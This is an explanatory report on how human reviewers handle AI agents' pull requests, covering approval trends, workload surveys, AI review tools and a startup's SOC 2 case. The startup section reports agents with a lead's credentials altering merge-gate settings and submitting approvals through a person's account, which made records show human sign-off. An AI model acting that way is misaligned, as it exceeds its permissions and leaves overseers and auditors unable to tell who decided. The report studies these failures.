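The paper doesn't make clear how the researchers formed the ten steps. They may have divided each person's own reviews into ten parts, or they may have ordered all 11,429 reviews by whether each was its reviewer's first, second or fiftieth, and then divided the whole list. With the second method, the last step would contain only the busiest reviewers, who may always have approved more. The first method seems more likely, because approval averages 29.3% over the first five steps and 36.7% over the last five, very close to the figures for the early and late halves.

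Busy reviewers still count for more in these averages because they wrote more reviews. When the researchers gave each person equal weight, approval still rose between the halves, from 30.5% to 36.6%, so the busiest reviewers do not account for the rise.

The ten-step comparison probably exaggerates the change for another reason. Reviewers often comment on a pull request once or twice before they approve it. The data contain 16,895 human reviews and, going by Russo's figures, only about 8,100 pull requests with any formal review, an average of at least two human reviews each. A person's first review in the data is always their first on some pull request, while their last is often the one that settled it. Approvals would therefore be less common in the first step than in the last even if nobody's standards had changed.

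This can't explain the whole rise, since average approval also rose in the middle steps, from 30.5% in steps three to five to 34.1% in steps six to eight. But the rise of six or seven points between the halves is more trustworthy than the 14.5-point rise between the first and last steps.

### Trust, backlog or habituation

*Habituation at the Gate* considers three explanations for the rising approval and fewer comments. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserves approval, they may have been clearing a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

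If reviewers approved more because agents were steadily improving, approval should depend mainly on the date. To check this, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%. This is only weak evidence against steady improvement as the explanation, because each person's experience and the date increase together and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. It also can't separate trust from habituation, since both grow with experience.

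The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approval. But size is a poor measure of quality, because a better agent could write the same number of lines with fewer mistakes.

Comparison with human pull requests in the same projects provides a stronger check. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten points higher. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient in general. The result also counts against a simple version of the backlog explanation, in which overloaded reviewers approve everything.

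This comparison tracks groups because only 26 reviewers had enough data to be compared individually. The July figure for human work, 22.2%, is based on just 207 reviews, probably because AIDev's human pull requests run from January to June, the range given in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). The study behind the comparison also doesn't explain why approval of human work fell. Developers may have given agents the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, which would raise the approval rate for agents' work and lower the rate for human work even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

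The researchers argue for habituation mainly from the drop in comments. They reason that reviewers who merely trusted agents more would still inspect the code as thoroughly, yet the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But comments mostly record problems, so someone who reads just as carefully and finds fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more often. Justified trust would therefore produce the same correlation. To distinguish it from habituation, researchers would need to know how long reviewers spent reading, which the public record does not include.

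The longer waits fit the backlog explanation better, because waits grow steeply when reviewers are close to their limit, as the queueing formula earlier showed. But reviews that came later were not significantly more likely to be approvals, so a backlog may explain the delay but not the approvals.

The rise is statistically clear only for Copilot, whose 241 repeat reviewers increased their approval rate by 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the margins of error include no change. The study does not consider a possible fourth explanation, that maintainers get better at assigning work to Copilot. The maintainer who reviews Copilot's change may also have given it the task, and could learn with practice which tasks suit Copilot and how to describe them. Copilot's pull requests would then need fewer comments and deserve approval more often. This learning would depend on experience, apply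 only to agents and leave the size of changes the same, so it fits the controls about as well as habituation does.

The study shows that repeat reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more faults, because nobody knows which of these pull requests were faulty. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment could show a fall in the catch rate over a session because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

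### Whether the agents' code improved

The main evidence missing from this dispute is a measure of whether agents' code improved between a reviewer's early and late reviews. Other studies have measured the quality of agents' code, but they compare it with human code instead of following it over time.

Kraishan tracked merged changes for 90 days, looking for later commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages indicated that they undid earlier work. Such commits followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's, 12.5% of Copilot's and 14.5% of Devin's. The difference between Copilot and humans could easily be due to chance. Kraishan searched only the file that each pull request had changed most, and the count could include commits that undid someone else's change to that file.

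Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones, but they made corrections, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review, the maintenance burden of its agent code was about 6% higher. This is consistent with review catching faults, though projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

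However, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that the result about corrections depends on how researchers classify the reasons for changing a line. Keyword rules and language models led to different conclusions, and the models agreed with human judges much better than the rules did. It is therefore still disputed whether agents' code in this period was worse than people's, and there is even less evidence about whether it improved.

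None of these studies directly tests whether reviewers' extra trust was justified. That would require comparing pull requests that the same people approved early and late, and counting the serious faults found afterwards. If the share of faulty approvals stayed level or fell while approval rose, the trust was justified. If that share rose, reviewers were letting more faulty changes through, whether from habit or from pressure. AIDev's records and Kraishan's method would allow a rough version of this comparison.

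### What reviewers want, and who does the work

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI than the approval figures suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. If part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 44% said they would block an AI's change until the doubt was resolved, compared with 19% for a human's.

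Respondents also wanted different evidence for an AI's change than for a human's. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour for a human's change, compared with 24% for an AI's. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases was 29% for a human's change and 55% for an AI's. Several distrusted tests written by an AI because these may contain the same mistaken assumption as the code. Reviewers avoid that problem by working through the cases themselves, but this takes them more time than any other kind of evidence they could choose.

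These answers can be consistent with the rise in approvals, because reviewers can hold agents to a higher standard and still relax it over time. In January 2025 they did approve agents' work less often than people's. The survey also asked respondents to compare the two directly, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. If experience made reviewers less cautious, those who had reviewed many AI pull requests should distrust them less. The survey found only a weak tendency in that direction (a correlation of −0.13).

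In an experiment summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions, some labelled as human work and some as AI work. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A reviewer who means to be strict with AI may still approve a bad change because it is hard to follow, which is another reason not to rely on what reviewers say about themselves.

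The same 239 people answered questions about workload for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Since AI pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen the number they had to review increase. Most objected to submitters who left the explaining and testing to the reviewer, rather than to AI itself. The paper calls this "reviewability debt". One respondent thought it unfair when a tool "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

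Many respondents protect their time by putting off AI pull requests. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description, and 51% were more likely to do so when it was very large and not divided into parts. Some (13%) said they now review AI pull requests last, which would lengthen waiting times without any closer reading. In open answers about how they communicate, more than a quarter described a more businesslike tone or less mentoring when the code came from an AI. As a result, newcomers who use AI but want to learn may get less guidance.

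Some respondents proposed rules for their own teams, such as a limit on how many AI pull requests one contributor can have open, or a requirement that database changes come with a plan for undoing them. Others would send changes that affect passwords or permissions to the person responsible for that code. The survey did not test these proposals. A limit on open pull requests reduces the load directly and works even if reviewers become less attentive.

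### Rotation, audits of approval runs and personal dashboards

*Habituation at the Gate* proposes three remedies aimed at individual reviewers but does not test them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, have a second person inspect the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, and show reviewers how their approval rates change alongside later defects.

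Rotation would help if attention fades with repetition and recovers after a break. The study does not report whether people who stopped reviewing agents' work for a few weeks were stricter when they returned, though the dates in AIDev might make it possible to check. If reviewers approve more because they have learned what an agent does well, rotation would waste that knowledge. It would also leave the total work unchanged and pass some of it to people who know the code less well. A small project may have only one or two people who can review a given part of the code.

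A personal dashboard would mostly show random variation. Someone with 17 reviews and a steady one-in-three approval rate would often see a difference of 20 percentage points or more between the first and second halves of their reviews. The shifts in the study varied by about that much between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so it is hard to tell which reviewers really changed. Defects are even rarer than approvals, and if 5% of pull requests had a serious fault, a set of 17 would include fewer than one faulty pull request on average. Figures for a whole team over several months would be more informative, but they would not show whether any one reviewer should slow down.

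Audits of approval runs look more promising, although a long run is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95% of an agent's pull requests were sound, a perfect reviewer would have a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. A reviewer who knew what length of run triggered an audit could also avoid one by requesting a trivial change now and then. Audits are still useful because a second reading can find faults that the first reviewer missed. To test whether long runs are worth targeting, a team could have someone reread approvals from long runs and a random sample of other approvals, without knowing which were which. If the long runs contained more missed faults, they would be a useful warning sign. If not, the team would do better to choose approvals for rereading at random.

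## Review queues inside large software companies

Researchers inside a company can ask reviewers whether they had time to read a change as carefully as they wanted, which GitHub's public records do not show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The paper does not name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, because the researchers began with the people who had commented on the most pull requests. For the survey, they drew a random sample of everyone who had recently commented on a pull request. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

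Over the previous six weeks, 62% of respondents had found it difficult to keep up with reviews, and 18% had not. Keeping up had become harder for 56% since their colleagues began writing code with AI and easier for 22%, while the rest saw no change. The table shows how often respondents had particular problems and whether these had become more or less common over the same period.

| | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
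|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

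Reviewing also left 56% of respondents more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee described suddenly losing the patience "to sit and read line by line".

Some authors submit code they have not read. When one reviewer asked about a choice in the code, the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another reviewer spent much of his time coaching an agent through the change's author, who only passed his comments along. Reviewers used to read less closely when an author had a good record, but that record means little if nobody knows how much of the change the author wrote or checked. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny she would give an intern's.

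In *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, Greiler, who has advised companies on code review for over ten years, treats overload and unchecked submissions as separate failures. Overloaded reviewers cannot keep up even if every author is careful, whereas unchecked submissions come from authors who leave their own checking to the reviewer. Extra reviewers would relieve the overload but do little to make authors check their work.

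Pull request descriptions did improve, probably because AI writes them, and respondents saw the same mistakes repeated across pull requests slightly less often than before. The interviewees, who had heavier loads, reported more repeated mistakes. Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and those frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. The survey's comparisons with the past also rely on memory, and only 282 to 317 people answered each of those in the table.

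### Longer reviews at 655 companies

Activity records from other companies suggest that reviewers now do more work on each change. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity, calendars, staff records and records from Jira, a task-tracking system. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

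Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. Suppose approval time rose from 10 to 16 hours at a firm that adopted agents, and from 10 to 11 hours at firms still without them. Chen and Stratton would then attribute five of the six extra hours to the agents.

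This assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended heavily on how long security and legal approval took, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. But if a firm bought agents as part of a wider effort to increase output, its review load might have grown anyway.

The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The software writer Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates of what happened after firms adopted agents:

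| | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira tasks | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

The August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision before approval. If reviewers had started approving changes with little scrutiny, that share would have fallen, with quicker approvals and fewer comments.

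Finished work grew much less than code, and the rise in resolved tasks is only borderline significant. Chen and Stratton's August version, with data up to March, found no significant rise and ruled out one above 12%, so their estimate moved noticeably when they updated the data. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding shrank by the time software was released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. Extra AI effort is of little use without more human effort at this level, and would be useless without it if the elasticity were zero.

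Woodruff attributes the gap between code and finished work to reviewers catching faults and sending changes back. Earlier the same week he had written that most overloaded teams rubber-stamp changes, but he withdrew that claim after reading the study. His explanation is plausible, but the gap could also come from changes stuck in the queue, code that nobody needed, or tasks split into more pull requests. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is some evidence that review still worked, though Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages.

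### How reviews can take longer and still be too shallow

The two studies seem to disagree. Many respondents in Newman and colleagues' study review less thoroughly than they would like, while reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied take longer and comment more.

Reviews can take longer without reviewers reading more. GitHub does not record reading time, so the 58.5% rise in active review time probably includes periods when the author was revising the change or the reviewer was doing something else. Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as the number of lines. If both estimates are right, reviewers spent about as much time on each line as before.

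Spending the same time per line may no longer be enough. Woodruff writes that Chen and Stratton's model implies the incoming pull requests are worse, and reviewers can find more faults in such code while also missing more. Suppose ten changes used to contain 50 faults and reviewers found 40 of them. If ten changes now contain 80 faults and reviewers find 55, their comments have risen by 38%, about as much as in the study, but the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 69%, and 25 faults get through instead of 10. More comments therefore don't prove that review is giving better protection, though these numbers are invented and the flat bug reports are evidence against a decline that large.

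Averages can also hide changes that nobody read. Greiler cites figures covering 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics. As AI adoption rose, median review time increased by about 440%, but about 31% more pull requests were also merged without any review. Unreviewed changes have no review time, so they don't lower the average. Greiler also describes an analysis by the software company Salesforce in which review delays grew each quarter, while the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce concluded that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. Both sets of figures come from companies with products to sell, but it is plausible that reviewers work harder on the changes they can manage and give up on the rest.

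A LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers suggests that people can review a change without fully understanding it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). LeadDev is a publisher for engineering managers, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI review tool and benefits if human review looks overstretched. Developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code at 82% of respondents' organisations. But 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

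The kind of organisation also matters. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company where management ordered staff to double their output with AI. Newman and colleagues report that the review load rose to match and AI review largely replaced human review. Awan (2026) found in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* that reviews in public projects became faster and more permissive, but this also happened in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause.

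The typical company in Chen and Stratton's data has probably put more effort into review, but not enough for the volume of code and the condition it is in. That would explain both the extra comments and the reviewers' sense that they are falling short. These findings don't show how many faults a given company's reviewers miss. To measure that, the company would need to plant known faults, which neither study did.

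### AI reviewers and the workload

At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 93% of respondents had seen comments from an AI review bot, and 82% had used AI to review code themselves. 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said it had made them slower.

Yet respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who had not. The researchers also looked at how often respondents used AI for review, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI-written code arrived.

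People with the longest review queues have the most reason to use AI, so a survey can find that AI users have more difficulty with reviews even if AI reduces their workload. One interviewee built his own review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose one developer reviews 20 changes a week without AI, at 30 minutes each, which takes 10 hours. A colleague reviews 40 changes and uses AI to cut the time to 20 minutes each. She spends more than 13 hours reviewing, so a survey would record that she has more difficulty, although she would have needed 20 hours without AI.

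The survey also could not easily detect a benefit that everyone shared, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review and could serve as a comparison. If faster reviews encourage authors to submit more changes, AI could shorten each review without shortening the queue. To measure the effect, the company could give a new review tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare their queues and missed faults with those of the other teams.

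The 78% figure is also an opinion about quality. Among respondents, 54% saw AI comments miss important problems at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had not read a change closely enough after relying on AI. Respondents used AI most often to understand a change, which can make careful reading faster or replace it. They could name something that helped with most of the problems with AI review, such as giving the AI the team's own instructions, but they named nothing that helped with overreliance.

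### Checking by authors before review

Newman and colleagues also asked which measures help most with the review load. For measures other than AI review tools, respondents marked those they had used or seen and picked the two most helpful. The table shows nine of the fourteen measures.

| | Used or seen in use | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
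| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with a passing build for example, before review | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Changes above a certain size are blocked | 18% | 11% |
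| Management measures and prioritises code quality | 24% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

This ranking simply counts votes, and some of them must have gone to measures the voter had never seen in use. Of every 100 people, 13 had seen none of the fourteen measures. The other 87 could have cast at most 174 votes, or two each, but the published shares add up to 189.

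For measures that involve AI review, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model. People could choose favourites only among measures they had used or seen, so a simple count would favour the common ones. The model instead gives each measure a "worth", and all the worths add up to one:

chance of being ranked first = worth of the measure / total worth of the measures the person could choose from

Having authors run an AI review before submitting ranked first, with a worth of 0.29, and using several AI passes or agents on one pull request ranked second, with 0.20. Someone who knew only these two would prefer the first 59% of the time (0.29 / 0.49). The margins of error overlap, so even the order of the top two is somewhat uncertain.

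Both rankings are based on opinion. Newman and colleagues warn that a measure people find helpful may not improve reviews, and reviewers might well like one that saves them time but lets more faults through.

Still, author checks are likely to help. If the author has already fixed the obvious faults, the reviewer does not have to find them, comment on them and read the revised version. One engineering manager has his team run a shared review agent before opening a pull request, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did. Another interviewee wants a clear signal that a change is ready for human review, because reviewing a version that agents will revise ten more times wastes time.

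How much author checks relieve the queue depends on who does them. The invented team from the first section needed 30 hours a day to read its agents' changes and had ten. If author checks cut reading time by a third, the team would still need 20 hours for reading, and the same five engineers would also have to do the checks. At 20 minutes for each of the team's 40 daily changes, checking would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineers would have to submit fewer changes. Much of the value of author checks is probably that they would limit the agents' output in this way.

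When an author only starts an AI review and lets the agent fix whatever it finds, the code may be cleaner, but nobody has understood it. Greiler argues that an agent-written summary or a ticked box cannot show that the author did the work. Reviewers need evidence of what the author understood, chose and verified. Half of the respondents who could compare said that authors were more often unable to explain their changes, so a short conversation about the riskiest part of the change would probably reveal more than a form.

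Written team knowledge helps both the agents that write code and those that review it. Much of what experienced staff know about a codebase, such as which old patterns nobody should copy, is undocumented, so agents repeat those patterns when they find them in the code. Writing the rules down takes time, and one interviewee found that agents applied some decisions more strictly than intended, which created extra work. Somebody therefore has to keep correcting the documents.

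### Time and credit for reviewing

Developers often have more to gain from writing code than from reviewing it. One interviewee mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week" (pull requests), and others thought such counts weighed more in performance reviews than quality did. Another complained that managers hear that AI can do a task in 40 minutes and forget that someone must review the result. Another said of hurried authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A careful reviewer therefore delays colleagues and has less time for the work that earns credit.

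Newman and colleagues recommend that companies make reviewing visible, count it in performance evaluations and give it more resources. They also warn against targets for lines of code, review speed or numbers of pull requests, all of which AI makes easy to inflate. A target for completed reviews would also be easy to inflate, because the quickest way to meet it is to approve changes without reading them. Rewarding comments would encourage trivial ones. A company could instead reserve a fixed number of hours for reviewing and have someone check a random sample of approved changes, so that reviewers' credit depends partly on what they missed.

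Few companies collect the information this would need. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation tracked no review metrics at all. More respondents said their organisation tracked how much text its AI tools processed (30%) than said it tracked faults that reached users (22%).

CodeRabbit puts more of the responsibility on authors. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their changes until their record improves. This gives authors a reason to check their work, but CodeRabbit has published no results. Serious defects are also rare enough that a careless engineer could keep a clean record for months.

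Adding reviewers takes longer than adding agents. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new employee cannot take over that work at once, and developers learn the code partly by reviewing it. One interviewee hesitated to automate his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. If overloaded reviewers stop reading closely, a company may later have fewer people able to review well. The survey gives only mixed support for this worry, as 43% thought review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the code and 38% disagreed.

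Managers also have a strong financial reason to hurry reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff fears that companies will pursue the larger increase by lowering the standard for approval, since approval times also fall when reviewers stop trying to understand changes. These figures are projections, but the incentive exists even if the true difference is much smaller.

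### Attention to design and intent

In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This is partly because authors now discuss designs less before writing code, since an agent can build a version to try out almost at once. The reviewer may therefore be the first colleague to question the whole idea.

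When asked how they divide their attention, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they examined in a pull request. Some 36% judged the risk of a change before deciding how closely to read it, 34% set aside more time for review, and 30% kept to a smaller part of the codebase. The researchers ranked these approaches with the same kind of model, but the estimated worths of the eight approaches ranged only from 0.09 to 0.16, with wide margins of error. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer one approach to another.

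Reviewers can judge intent faster if the author states it. One manager asks his team to keep a plan with each change to explain the design and the reasons for it. A reviewer can reject a bad plan without reading thousands of lines, and can compare a good one with the code. Newman and colleagues suggest that review tools present the author's intent as prominently as the diff, while keeping the code easy to access.

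This division of labour works only if something else catches the detailed faults. Interviewees who trusted AI review to catch defects felt comfortable concentrating on design, but more than half of the survey respondents regularly saw AI miss important problems. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers could not consistently tell which changes needed closer scrutiny. One interviewee described an AI's fix that had a sound purpose and solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail. The team discovered the damage only after merging the change.

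## Approvals submitted by agents through a person's account at a fintech startup

Security auditors also rely on approval records as evidence of separation of duties, the principle of dividing a sensitive task among several people so that nobody can misuse their access without an accomplice. For instance, under the US government guidance reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who manage access to a system should not also manage its audits. For software changes, the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* states that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. An approval from a second account is evidence of separation of duties only if a second person made the decision.

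*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a team where agents submitted many of the approvals. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but a second person does not have to review them. Bashi chose to offer second-person reviews as evidence that it controlled changes this way. Every change to the main branch, the team's shared version of the code, needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

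The engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers, who both wrote and reviewed code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and passed on approvals, and another did the merging. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his account, and the engineers' sessions used theirs.

Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and he counted another 428 because they came from his account, which agents nearly always used. He was able to check 342 of the unmarked ones against saved session transcripts, and agents had opened 330 of those.

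The table shows how many merges met the rule, excluding 63 routine bot updates. A merge met the rule if the exact version merged had an approval and a passing test run before the merge.

| | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, elsewhere | 10 | 4 |

For most of the first period, administrators could merge without an approval. Agents with the lead's credentials could also change the gate's settings, and sometimes did before 3 October. After that date, every merge to the main branch had a valid approval, but for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid one through Manji's account.

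### One change from opening to merge

Manji traces one fairly typical change from this last period. An engineer's account opened a pull request with 922 changed lines, and the required test passed. A script then brought the change up to date with the main branch. The other engineer's account approved this final version, and the test passed on it. Manji's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later.

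| Step | What the records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Agent markers on all four of the engineer's sets of changes | How much the agent wrote, and whether the engineer read it |
| Opening | Which account opened the pull request | Whether the engineer or an agent opened it |
| Testing | The required test passed on the final version before the merge | What the test covered at the time |
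| Approval | A second account approved the final version | Who decided, and what they had read |
| Merge | Manji's account merged it, and when | On whose instruction |

The transcripts fill some of these gaps, but only for sessions on Manji's own machine. They show that from 28 September his account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and that an agent submitted every approval. In the intended routine, a session reviewed the engineer's change, confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest version, and approved it through Manji's account. The 71 merges met the rule this way. In 57 of them, the engineer's change also carried agent markers, so one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval. GitHub's record showed one person approving a colleague's work.

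Manji had made some of these decisions himself and told a session to pass them on. He had left others to sessions he had instructed to look hard for faults. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept. The account name on an approval identifies only the login that was used, so it can't establish who had the authority to accept the change or whether that person used it.

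The other 192 merges were approved from the engineers' accounts, and most were of changes that Manji's sessions had opened. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and could not check whether agents had submitted some of these approvals too, so these merges are not a clean comparison group.

He also did not measure whether the 71 changes contained more faults than the 192. Someone could look for later corrections to both groups, but if 5% of all these changes had a serious fault, there would be only three or four faulty changes among the 71 and nine or ten among the 192, too few for a reliable comparison.

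The study covers one small team. Manji, who led the team, directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The central count is more reliable than this might suggest, because it comes from GitHub's records and saved commands. Manji checked 15 of the matches between commands and approvals by hand, and all were correct. It is not known how common this way of working is at other companies.

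Public records could easily miss approvals that agents submit through a person's account. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, examined 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev collection and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of those first. For the other 21, the records don't show whether an agent made the decision or a rule that people had set up in advance triggered the merge. Chung and Hassan conclude that the authority to merge remains almost entirely human. However, they identified agents by account type and by words such as "bot" or "copilot" in the account's name. They would have counted Manji's account as human, so it is better to treat their figure as the share of merges made through openly automated accounts. Counts of AI-only review in public projects may have the same weakness.

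### What the two engineers read

Manji also asked the two engineers to rate statements about how they review on a scale of 1 to 5. The first gave a 3 and the second a 4 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. They were less sure that they could tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change, rating this 2 and 3.

The first engineer uses review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then reads the findings and the exact text to be posted, and decides whether to block the change and which problems need a follow-up. The engineer leaves it to the agents to read the code line by line and confirm that the author applied earlier suggestions. The second engineer looks at the tests the agent wrote and whether the code is more complicated than necessary.

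Engineers who only judge the agents' findings cannot catch a fault the agents missed, so the engineers' own checks matter most. Both engineers said their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first had found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine but passed in the automated checks. The second mentioned trying boundary values, or inputs at the edge of what the program should accept. Reading the diff alone, "like a model would", had added little.

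This suggests that a reviewer with a spare hour should run the change on real data before rereading what an agent has already read. However, the suggestion is based on only two people's answers to their own manager.

The records provide little evidence of whether the engineers had enough time. From 28 September, their accounts gave 259 approvals that still stood at the end, with a median of 6.5 per reviewer on days when they approved anything. That median seems manageable, but it excludes approvals that GitHub later cancelled and does not account for the time both engineers spent writing code. The median time from opening to merge also rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours once the team worked under the rule. Manji does not attribute the increase to the rule, because the testing system and the volume of work changed in the same weeks.

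### Two approvals with unmet conditions

Just after the study period, the first engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", which was that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the precondition being met. The engineer later opened the fix for one of them as a separate pull request. Manji does not say what happened with the other.

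In these reviews, the engineer had found a real problem and decided what should happen about it, but had put the decision in the text of an approval, where the merge gate could not use it. Manji advises requesting changes instead. According to GitHub's manual, an outstanding request for changes blocks merging into a protected branch, although others with the right permission can dismiss it if the reviewer is unavailable.

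### What an auditor could conclude

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look. He expects the auditor to assume he gave the approvals himself unless the company explains otherwise, and he plans to disclose how agents submitted them. No auditor has yet examined the evidence.

Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), issued by their US regulator, the PCAOB, states that a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. The auditor should find out what the reviewer looked for, how they followed up anything odd, and whether they had the competence and authority to do the job. In the alert's worked example, the auditor also repeats the reviewer's analysis and compares results. The alert covers financial reporting and does not bind SOC 2 auditors. Applied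 to Bashi, its approach would cast doubt on the engineers' approvals as well as the 71, because those are also only sign-offs until someone asks how the engineers reviewed the changes. Laws that require a human decision raise the same problem.

SLSA, a framework for judging how far to trust a piece of software, sets a stricter standard. At the highest level for source code, its *Source* document requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change, and defines a trusted person as a human. The two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

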